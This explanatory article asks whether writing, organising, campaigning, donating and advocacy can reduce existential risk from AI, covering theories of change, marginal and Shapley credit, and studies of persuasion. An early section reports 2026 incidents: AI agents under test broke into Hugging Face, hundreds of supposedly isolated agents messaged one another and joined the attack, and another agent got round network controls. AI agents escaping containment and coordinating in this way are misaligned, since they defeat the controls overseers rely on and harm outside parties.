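# Can people without specialist skills help reduce existential risk from AI? Writing, organising and advocacy

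## What counts as non-technical work, and how could it lower the risk?

Existential risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Most people who work full time on reducing it are researchers, engineers or policy specialists. Many others worry about it and often ask whether they could make a catastrophe less likely through activities such as writing about the subject, joining a campaign, marching, giving money or running an office. These are examples of non-technical work, which covers any contribution other than research or engineering on AI systems.

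Some non-technical work probably helps, but nobody can yet say by how much. There is some evidence that it moves people into new careers and helps particular bills pass. People can only argue about whether those careers and laws lower the risk, because nobody can observe the risk directly. Some work may achieve nothing, and some may backfire.

### The risk and the doubts about it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are competing to build systems that outperform people at almost every intellectual task, and none of them claims to know how to keep such a system reliably under control. A system with aims its makers did not intend might escape control for good if it could also evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist a shutdown. These conditions come from the International AI Safety Report, as summarised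 by a law firm in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which adds that experts differ widely on how likely this is. Sceptics mostly doubt that AI will advance so quickly or act so independently. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see AI as a "normal" technology like electricity and object to treating it "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). According to a course page from Aalborg University, they expect its effects to unfold over decades, slowly enough for existing institutions to keep control. Part of their evidence is that regulation already slows the use of AI in high-consequence work such as medicine. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds with the case of a major website that released an untested update to its chatbot, which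 promptly named itself "MechaHitler". That is a fair example of haste, but a chatbot on a social network is very different from a medical device.

Estimates of the probability depend on who is asked and what harm they are asked about. In a 2023 survey cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The audience at the Harvard event in that study gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, which probably reflects who attends such events more than the size of the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at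 10–25%. Higher figures often refer to much smaller harms. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, which has little bearing on extinction.

Events in 2026 made the worry about control more concrete. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent AI evaluation group METR, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, called the incident possibly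 the most important early warning shot so far. OpenAI then halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to its report *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After another agent got round network controls on 20 September, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool-using runs of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

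### Who lacks which skills

Specialist skills are trained ability in machine learning, the discipline behind current AI, or in law, policy analysis or government. People who say they have none may mean that they cannot do machine learning, that they know nothing about policy, or that they have no transferable professional skills, such as managing staff, editing, keeping accounts or organising a conference. People can easily confuse these meanings and conclude too much from a lack of machine learning skills.

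Advocacy groups typically don't require a technical background, and former political staffers are among the candidates they most want, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*. Some advocates told 80,000 Hours that applicants overestimate how much deep subject knowledge the work takes. People have also entered the field without policy training. Avital, a writer and researcher who now writes for 80,000 Hours, went to graduate school in medieval history because she assumed that AI safety wanted only technical talent and money. In 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers*, Avital describes learning that research organisations also need people to recruit staff, run events, raise money and explain their work to outsiders. John Sherman had spent decades in television and video production and knew nothing about AI until he read a 2023 magazine article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer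 who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Sherman now runs a nonprofit that talks to the general public about the risk, according to his interview in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Both of them, though, already had a trade, and employers are short of people with that sort of experience. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a career review, covers chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and programme managers, and reports that hiring managers rarely meet applicants who combine real management experience with knowledge of AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also calls for mid-career professionals and support staff. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, one policy institute, IAPS, received thousands of applications for a round of its three-month policy fellowship but heard from only a few qualified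 people for a job helping to run it. The same guide tells readers that they need no specific experience or credentials. Both can be true if employers ignore certificates but still reject most applicants, which matters to anyone thinking of quitting a job to apply. 80,000 Hours also exists partly to steer people into these careers, so its guides may be slightly too optimistic about them.

Someone without any transferable skill is unlikely to get a paid job in the field at first, but can still volunteer, attend events and give money.

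### The kinds of work

Non-technical work on AI risk falls into six rough kinds, and many people do more than one.

- Writers and video makers explain the risk to people who have not met the idea. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, supports people who make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.
- Organisers run local groups, reading circles and courses. BlueDot Impact, a team of seven, teaches introductory courses on AI safety that have reached more than 7,000 people, by 80,000 Hours' count. A casual dinner or a meetup can be the start of a new group.
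- Campaigners press lawmakers to support or oppose particular measures. Professionals meet legislators and their staff; volunteers telephone voters, knock on doors and call their own representatives.
- Protesters gather in public. In March 2026 the Stop the AI Race march drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, by Transformer's estimate.
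- Operations and event staff hire people, book rooms, deal with vendors and keep fellowships running, so that researchers can do research.
- Donors pay for any of these, or for research. Large funders dominate: the team at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, that pays for training and recruitment gave away over $150 million in 2025, as its staff member Asya wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. A private donor therefore has to look for projects that such funders have missed or turned down.

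### Four routes to a lower risk

None of this work acts directly on AI systems, so it needs a theory of change, which is a stated chain of steps from an action to its intended outcome. The chain fails if any step fails. A prospective volunteer also has to consider marginal impact, the difference that one more unit of effort makes given what everyone else is already doing. Marginal impact depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the person had not acted, and on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work anyway. Dividing credit among many contributors to one result is a separate problem. Non-technical work has four main routes to lowering the risk.

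Field-building, which brings people, money and institutions into AI safety, is the route that 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving recommend most strongly. An organiser runs a course or student group, and someone who attends takes the risk seriously, changes plans and finds a job in research or policy where their work makes AI safer. Field-building appeals because a person who persuades one equally able friend to spend a career on the problem nearly doubles their own contribution, as Asya puts it, provided such friends are open to persuasion. In 2023, Coefficient Giving tested whether they are by asking 329 people, who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that its team was funding, and a quarter named a university group.

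The most doubtful step is the assumption that the recruit would not have come anyway, which a list of influences cannot settle. The survey also left out everyone who attended a group and then did something else, and the funder was partly evaluating its own grants. A later step is also doubtful because some critics think the field has, on balance, sped up AI development. If they are right, a new recruit does harm.

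Work aimed at voters and politicians tries to change public opinion. A writer, canvasser or protester makes some members of the public worried enough to contact a representative or change their vote. Politicians notice, and a law or treaty that had no backers gains some. Influencing decision-makers through public pressure is called the outside game, and influencing them through private access is called the inside game. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies policymakers, divides a politician's progress into four levels: aware that serious people see a big problem, convinced of it, actively pushing for safety, and pushing even at some personal sacrifice. By its author's count, 40 sitting members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and roughly three have reached the top level.

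The weakest link in this chain is between public worry about AI and treating existential risk as a priority. Voters dislike AI, and in an NBC News poll their net view of it was worse than their view of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Yet a 2025 poll by Seismic found existential risk at the bottom of the public's list of AI concerns in every demographic group. Advocates also face opposition funded by industry. Leading the Future, a pro-AI network of super PACs, has reported raising more than $75 million. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to or coordinate with candidates.

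Advocates disagree about whether to build a popular movement when the public is worried about other things. Anton Leicht, a commentator, told Transformer that a movement like this would take up causes that draw crowds, such as child safety or a halt to data centres, drop extinction and damage the field's reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organised constituencies will shape the result. Seismic's ranking supports both arguments, because a broad coalition would be far larger than one built on extinction alone but could win most of its demands without addressing extinction at all. It is hard to check whether public pressure influences politicians, because opinion shifts for many reasons at once. Some researchers look for natural experiments, which use chance variation, such as rain on the day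 of a protest, instead of random assignment.

A campaign for a particular law needs only enough support to pass one bill. Advocates help to draft the text, find a sponsor, build a coalition and get citizens to call their legislators; the legislature passes the bill, the executive signs it, and companies then behave more safely. California has tried this twice, according to 80,000 Hours. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB-1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required safety tests before release and assigned liability for certain harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it seven months later. Newsom then convened a panel, which suggested transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based SB-53 on those suggestions, with support from advocacy groups including the youth-led Encode AI, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

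To get that far, Wiener's office limited the bill to the largest companies and dropped the requirement for outside audits. The law requires frontier developers to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents. A bill can fail at many points before it is signed, but the most doubtful step is whether the law then makes companies behave more safely. Disclosure makes recklessness easier to see, but a company can publish a poor safety plan and carry on with it. Enforcement may also be weak. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* warns that Europe's AI Act may bring no meaningful penalties even where AI companies plainly fail to comply.

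The last route is to put pressure on the companies directly. Customers, employees, investors or watchdog groups make reckless decisions more damaging to a company, so its managers change course, and the change lasts. The QuitGPT boycott is aimed at customers, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Advocates can also work through officials. When OpenAI wanted to turn from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, two advocacy groups briefed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who later imposed several controls and safeguards. Of the people outside government, employees seem to have the most leverage, because AI companies can hardly replace them. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google staff signed a letter that stopped the company's work on AI for military targeting.

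Google has since announced that the US government may use its models for "all lawful purposes". This reversal shows the main weakness of this route, which is that a company can drop a promise once the pressure eases or a rival pulls ahead. A company can also satisfy its critics with gestures that make AI development look safer or more responsible than it is, a practice known as safety-washing. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after its own agents had got out of their test environments, which probably pushed the company harder than any boycott had.

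## How much of a shared result can one person claim?

Hundreds or thousands of people may work on a campaign for an AI law, and the law is only one influence on the risk. A rough estimate of what a single volunteer adds comes from multiplying three quantities:

*change in the campaign's chance of success × reduction in risk if it succeeds × the volunteer's share of the effort*

The numbers in this example are unmeasured assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose a campaign raises the chance that a law passes from 5% to 7%, and the law would cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The campaign then lowers the risk by 2 in 100,000 (0.02 × 0.001). If everyone on the campaign works 100,000 hours in total and one volunteer gives 100 of them, the volunteer's share is a thousandth of that reduction, or 2 in 100 million. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to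 160 expected lives saved.

"Expected" here means an average over all possible outcomes. In nearly all cases the volunteer's 100 hours save nobody, and in about one case in 50 million they prevent the death of everyone. The average also depends heavily on the guesses behind it. If the campaign's effect and the law's effect were both ten times smaller, the average would be 1.6 lives, and if both were ten times larger, it would be 16,000.

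The example so far assumes that the campaign can only help, but a real one might do harm, for instance by provoking AI companies to spend more on fighting regulation. If there is a 30% chance that the campaign does as much harm as it would otherwise do good, the volunteer's expected contribution falls to 64 lives, because 70% of 160 is 112 and 30% of 160 is 48. At a 50% chance of harm it is zero, and at 60% the volunteer causes 32 more deaths than they prevent, on average. At that 60% chance, 1,000 hours of work would raise the figure to 320. A volunteer who overestimates the law's benefit tenfold still does some good, but one who is wrong about whether the campaign helps may do harm. Someone with an afternoon to look into a campaign should therefore focus more on whether it is likely to help than on how much.

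### Average and marginal impact

Crediting the volunteer by their share of the hours spreads the campaign's whole effect evenly over all the work, which gives an average impact. But the volunteer's decision depends on marginal impact, which is the effect of 100 more hours. The two are equal only if every hour has the same effect.

Hours of campaign work usually differ in value. Early organisers tend to do the most valuable jobs, such as finding a sponsor for the bill and briefing the legislators most likely to listen. Later helpers do what remains, and may be phoning an office that has already logged hundreds of calls. Economists call this diminishing returns. Suppose also that the last 10,000 hours of the campaign add only 0.05 of the 2 percentage points. An hour at that stage then achieves a quarter as much as an average hour, and the volunteer's 160 expected lives become 40.

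Returns can also increase. A petition that needs 50,000 signatures to force a debate won't force one with 40,000, and a local group with two exhausted organisers may fold unless a third person joins. In such cases the next hour of work is worth more than the average hour. A prospective volunteer can learn a lot by asking what the campaign would do with another 100 hours. If the organisers have a list of urgent jobs that nobody is doing, the average probably understates what a newcomer would add.

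### Can one contribution make no difference?

Many people doubt that 100 hours could matter at all. If a senator's office has taken 4,000 calls about a bill, one more will surely not change the senator's mind, and the same reasoning applies to every caller.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this puzzle using examples of harmful acts. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a shopper buying a chicken from a butcher who orders another crate of 25 each time 25 chickens are sold. Only one buyer in 25 triggers an order, so most make no difference to how many chickens suffer. Shoppers who don't know which buyer they are have a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, or one chicken each on average. More generally, if *n* people act and one unknown act among them triggers a result of size *B*, each person's expected effect is *B*/*n*, the same as the average effect.

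Derek Parfit, whose work inspired Kagan's paper, had criticised similar reasoning in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984). The mistakes included ignoring small chances and effects too small for anyone to notice, according to the contents of Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics* (2021).

The threshold argument explains the third factor in the formula. A law either passes or fails, so it would be odd to credit the volunteer with a thousandth of one. But the volunteer's 100 hours may have a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting it passed. A law that cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 8 million lives in expectation, and dividing that by 50,000 gives 160 again.

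Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that 1/*n* is usually the wrong probability. (Consequentialism is the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong.) In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000, but a customer who knows the sales figures can be almost certain that this month's sales will stop well short of that. Buying one shirt would lead to one extra shirt on average only if it had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of making Richard print 5,000 more, and the chance is far lower.

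Budolfson thinks much of ordinary life works like Richard's business. Supermarkets throw some meat away or sell it for dog food, and suppliers keep some slack at every stage, so the effect of one purchase does not reach the farm. The slack can be small, as long as people can rely on it.

Elections are a useful test because researchers have estimated the chance that one vote decides the result. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used state polls from the week before the 2008 US presidential election. For each state, it estimated the chance that the winner would need that state's electoral votes, and the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. A single vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and a 1 in 60 million chance on average across the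 country. Econlib's *Sorry, Your Vote Doesn’t Count* cites the same figures to show that one vote almost never changes a large election. That is true, but it is consistent with Kagan's argument, because the rare vote that does decide an election affects millions of people.

The philosopher Toby Ord derives a minimum for this chance in *Casting the decisive vote*. He considers an election between two candidates with *n* other voters, and assumes that the probabilities of the possible results have a single peak. On at least one side of a tie, the probabilities then never fall as the results approach a tie. That side has about *n*/2 possible results, with a combined probability of at least *p*, the underdog's chance of winning. A tie is at least as likely as any of them, so its probability is at least 2*p*/*n*. In an evenly matched race, one vote therefore has at least a 1 in *n* chance of deciding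 the result. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, the minimum is 1 in 5*n*.

Other estimates are much lower. Jason Brennan, a philosopher, got roughly 1 in 10^2,659 for a presidential election by assuming that every voter independently backs one candidate with the same known probability, such as 50.5%. In an electorate of many millions, that candidate's share would then be almost exactly 50.5%, making a tie practically impossible. Ord objects that nobody knows the candidates' support so precisely beforehand. As a counterexample, he cites the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where 2,461,708 people voted and a single vote in one district decided control of the upper house.

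Both sides are right about the cases they have in mind, which differ mainly in how much anyone knows about the distance to the threshold. Richard's customers know it well, but voters in a close race do not, and Budolfson accepts that these voters may lack the reliable information on which the tiniest estimates depend. Ord warns that his own minimum is of little use to people in safe seats, or to a Californian voting for president, since a tie in California would probably mean that the Republicans had already won nearly everywhere else.

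The threshold reply therefore works for an AI campaign when the outcome is open and nobody can say how much more pressure would be enough, but not when a volunteer has good evidence that the decision is out of reach or already settled. California's governor vetoed SB-1047, so one more call to a legislator who already supported the bill probably did nothing to save it. But if a committee is known to be one vote short, a call to its undecided member may do much more than an average hour on the campaign.

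Kagan accepts that his argument is harder to apply where there is no threshold. In one of his examples, a thousand people each control a switch that adds a little current to a torture machine, and the victim cannot feel the difference any one switch makes. Public worry about AI may build up just as gradually. But this is less of a problem for campaigns, because legislators count votes, and a count has thresholds even if the opinion behind it changes smoothly.

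### Sharing the credit

Suppose the law passes. The campaign can truthfully claim that the bill would have failed without it, and so can the senator who sponsored the bill and each legislator in a one-vote majority. Each is claiming counterfactual credit, which is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without them. Because each can claim the full value of the law, their claims add up to many times that value.

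Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a different method, taken from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups divide what they produce together. A person's Shapley value is the amount they add to the result when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Two cases show how counterfactual credit and the Shapley value differ. In the first, Alice and Bob each have $1,000, and a project that needs $2,000 would produce 15 units of good. The project needs both contributions, so each person gets counterfactual credit for all 15 units, and their claims add up to 30. The Shapley value averages what each person adds over both orders of arrival. Whoever arrives first adds nothing and whoever arrives second adds 15, so each gets 7.5. In the second case, Newton and Leibniz invent calculus at about the same time. Either would have managed without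 the other, so neither gets any counterfactual credit, even though the world did get calculus. Under the Shapley method, the first to arrive adds everything and the second adds nothing, so each gets half.

How credit is assigned can change what people do. Suppose Alice and Bob could each fund a separate project worth 10 units instead of the joint project worth 15. If both want the most counterfactual credit, they will choose the joint project, because each can claim all 15 units, and the world will get 15 units. Under Shapley values, each gets only 7.5 units of credit for the joint project, so they will choose the separate projects and produce 20 units in total.

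But Shapley values can mislead a person whose partners have already decided. Parfit made this point about equal shares with a rescue example, retold in Philosophy Now. Four people can save 100 lives if they all take part, and no one else is available. One of the four could instead save 50 people alone elsewhere. A quarter-share of the rescue is only 25 lives, so a rescuer who counted shares would leave, and the 100 people would die. Shares also give the wrong answer when there are too many helpers. Kagan describes five people who save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Each can claim five lives, so by that count the fifth person was right to stay, even if they could have saved one other person who then died.

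For a single decision, counterfactual credit is the better guide as long as the person has a realistic idea of what others will do. A volunteer deciding whether to join a campaign that is going ahead anyway should ask what their own hours would change. Shapley values are more useful when several groups are still deciding what to do, or when a funder wants to compare their past results. Sempere gives the example of a charity, a research organisation, a public advocate and a donor who are all needed to save one life. If each spends $5,000, each can advertise a life saved for $5,000, although saving another life will cost $20,000 in total. Anyone comparing advocacy groups should be wary of a low "cost per law" calculated this way.

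Unlike Alice, Bob and the rescuers, people working on AI laws cannot list everyone involved and what each could do instead. The calculation also becomes unmanageable for large groups. For most volunteers, the practical lesson is to talk to the other groups before choosing what to do.

### If someone else would have done it

The question raised by Newton and Leibniz also arises in careers. A surgeon may perform 100 operations that save lives, but if that surgeon had chosen another job, someone else would probably have performed most of them. In its early years, 80,000 Hours used this example to explain replaceability, but it later thought that readers had taken the idea too far. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for perhaps discouraging people from taking jobs at high-impact organisations.

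The article gives several reasons why people are less replaceable than they think. An employer may not find anyone else suitable at the same salary. The person who gets the job is usually the strongest candidate, sometimes by a wide margin. The runner-up is then free to do something useful elsewhere, where they may displace someone else. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) argues that one must follow this whole chain of replacements, because comparing a person only with their immediate substitute gives the wrong answer. Someone in a good job does a great deal of good even if their true effect is half of what it appears to be.

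Under Sempere's method, each applicant's share of the credit shrinks as more people apply. Suppose three equally qualified people, who would otherwise be idle, apply for a post that produces 100 units of good. None of them gets any counterfactual credit, because either of the other two could fill the post. The Shapley value is about 8 units for each applicant and 75 for the organisation that created the post. With only one applicant, the applicant and the organisation get 50 each. So it probably does more good to create a useful position, or to apply for one that few people can fill, than to enter a crowded competition.

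Most non-technical work is unpaid, and replaceability works differently there. Campaigns seldom turn volunteers away, so each volunteer's hours usually add to the total. But those hours may not lead to anything extra, since another group might have organised the same meeting or published a similar article. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a journalist who covers neglected subjects and whose stories would probably never have appeared otherwise. The same could be true of someone who writes about AI risk for a local newspaper or in a language with little material on the subject, but probably not of someone who comments on a famous article.

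Being replaceable does not excuse causing harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and release it freely, when one release is enough to do all the damage. None of them makes a counterfactual difference, since the other nine would have done it anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the harm. 80,000 Hours says that on most moral views it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so.

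### A few efforts may do most of the good

The worked example treats the campaign as typical, but there may be no typical campaign. Where results are heavy-tailed, a small number of efforts account for most of the total, and the average is far above what most people achieve. The usual evidence that charitable work is like this is a review Ord published in 2013. It covered about 100 health measures in developing countries, and the best were around 50 times as cost-effective as the median and 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023). People's achievements can be similarly uneven. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* reports that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, make up more than two-thirds of the total market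 value. Among successful bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median.

If advocacy is like this, the 2 percentage points in the example could be an average over very different campaigns. Suppose 4 campaigns in 100 raise the chance that their law passes by 50 points, and the other 96 achieve nothing. The average is still 2 points, but a volunteer who picks a campaign at random will most likely have no effect. Choosing the right campaign would then matter far more than giving it a few extra hours.

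That advice is useful only to someone who can spot the best campaigns beforehand. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), which summarises research by Daniel and Todd, warns that people often oversell differences in performance. Start-ups and bestsellers also involve much luck, and a list of winners shows little about whether anyone could have predicted them. The pattern may also not carry over from health to other causes. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power law* traces the claim to Ord's study of global health and says people have since extended it to education, climate policy and voter turnout, and seem to apply it to existential risk too. Nobody has a comparable table for AI advocacy, because making one would require measuring how much each campaign lowered the risk.

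Extreme outcomes may also be harmful, a possibility that Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) call "the other heavy tail" in *Counterproductive Altruism*. One disastrous campaign could undo the good done by many modest ones, which is a reason for people without much experience to join a group with a good record before starting something ambitious alone.

### Do huge stakes justify anything?

Multiplying a very small chance by 8 billion lives can produce a large number for almost any action. A one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction is worth 8 expected lives, so by this arithmetic it is better than saving one person for certain. The same arithmetic could justify giving all your savings to a crank's scheme. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a tiny chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. They argue that if the method can justify almost anything,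 it gives no reason to support a particular campaign.

One reply is that ordinary civic acts have a similarly small chance of making the difference. The volunteer's chance in the example is 1 in 50 million, and Gelman and his colleagues estimated that the average American voter in 2008 had a 1 in 60 million chance of choosing the president. Few people regard voting as falling for Pascal's wager. The comparison is imperfect because the voting estimate was based on polls and past elections, whereas the numbers in the example are assumptions.

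Another reply is that ignoring small chances causes problems of its own. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that this is a serious problem for rational choice even if the policy covers only extremely remote possibilities. Part of the difficulty is that the answer then depends on whether one judges a group's effort as a whole or each member's contribution separately. In the example, 1,000 people give 100 hours each and together have a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing extinction, an average of 1 in 50 million per person. Under a rule of ignoring any chance below one in a million, the campaign would be worth running, but no single member's contribution would be worth making.

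These replies defend small probabilities that are based on evidence, but they give less support to made-up ones. Someone with no evidence about a scheme can as easily suppose that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction as of preventing it, and the two possibilities cancel out however many lives are at stake. The size of the stakes also cannot help anyone choose between two projects that both aim to prevent extinction, because it multiplies the value of both by the same amount.

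So the objection defeats an argument that relies on the stakes alone, but not every argument that includes a small probability. Before joining a campaign, a volunteer can reasonably ask who will make the decision it wants to influence, whether that person is still undecided, and what has worked on similar people before. The answers give the volunteer a basis for estimating the chance of making a difference, which can then be multiplied by the stakes. If the organisers can only cite the number of people who might die, the volunteer would do better to look for another campaign.

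## Do articles, books and videos about AI risk change what people think and do?

An article, book or video can affect its audience in four ways. The simplest is reach, or how many people see it. It may also change a belief, such as how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. It may change how much the issue matters to them compared with prices, jobs or war, which pollsters call salience. And it may lead them to act, for instance by writing to a representative, giving money or changing career.

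Creators know their reach fairly well, because online platforms count views. Several researchers have run experiments on whether this material changes beliefs, and polls give some idea of how prominent the issue is in people's minds. The evidence on whether people act is mostly a few counts of emails and some stories from people who changed career. Hardly anyone has checked whether effects last beyond the survey that measured them.

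### Changes in belief

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three online studies with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first and third studies, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

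The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. That is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, which could be chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many tests they ran. The headlines did not consistently distract people from present harms, which some critics fear talk of extinction does.

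The effect was small, but participants saw only five headlines, far less than someone gets from a whole book on the subject. However, people in a paid survey read what they are given, including headlines that most people would scroll past. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so the change in ratings may have faded within days. They also recorded whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article gives results only for the ratings.

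Smaller studies with weaker designs have reported more dramatic results. Noah Wilson, who had taken a BlueDot Impact course, gave 100 Americans one of four texts that took about three minutes to read. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson had no control group, a fifth of the participants were his friends and relatives, and he asked people directly whether the reading had changed their minds, which encourages them to say yes.

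Wilson also cites a statistic called Cohen's *f* (0.228) as evidence that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. In his analysis, that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it cannot show that reading any of them had an effect. A story about humanity gradually losing control did best, and an explanation of how AI systems take goals too literally did worst. With only 25 readers for each text, that difference could easily be due to chance.

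A live event may do more than a short text. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed people who came to hear Soares talk about his book in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35 and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and the rest did not change it.

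Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it. The newcomers had not started out noticeably less worried than everyone else, so they were not simply catching up. The arguments may have been new to them, or people who already know a debate may have less reason to change their minds after an hour of it.

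Kestin and Soares list the study's main weaknesses. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to report a higher number. The survey had no control group and no follow-up after that evening. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study.

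The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in the press, is unusual in claiming a lasting change. In a comment on an estimate of what AI safety videos cost, its founder reported that on average 22% of people persistently changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing one of the group's media pieces. From that rate, the group calculates that it has convinced about 1.8 million people. This total is much less certain than the 22% rate because it assumes that newspaper readers respond like survey participants, and the founder concedes that the audience estimates, mostly based on circulation, may be too high.

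### How much people care

People can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe without caring much about it. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey cited by Wilson, 22% of American adults thought it moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, yet 72% worried about AI little or not at all. So convincing more people that the risk exists may not produce a movement.

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to care about responsible AI, has studied this gap most closely. Its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) is based on a poll of about 10,000 people in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. They ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). When asked about AI specifically, 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about jobs. Several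 polls, including Seismic's, found that around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI.

Transformer reported that existential risk ranked last among the public's AI concerns. That ranking seems to come from a separate test that Seismic ran in October 2025, which measured how compelling people found particular messages, not how worried they were. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which was the least. They wanted to learn what would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative.

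Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Seismic's staff conclude that campaigners should start with everyday harms and then press for measures that would also help with existential risk, such as safety testing and independent audits.

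A forced-choice test always ranks some theme last, even if every message is persuasive, so this result cannot show that messages about existential risk have no effect. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One odd line about a chatbot therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst almost equally often. Participants did not sign or send anything, and Seismic's focus groups suggest that a compelling message may not lead to political action, because people who feared for their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain.

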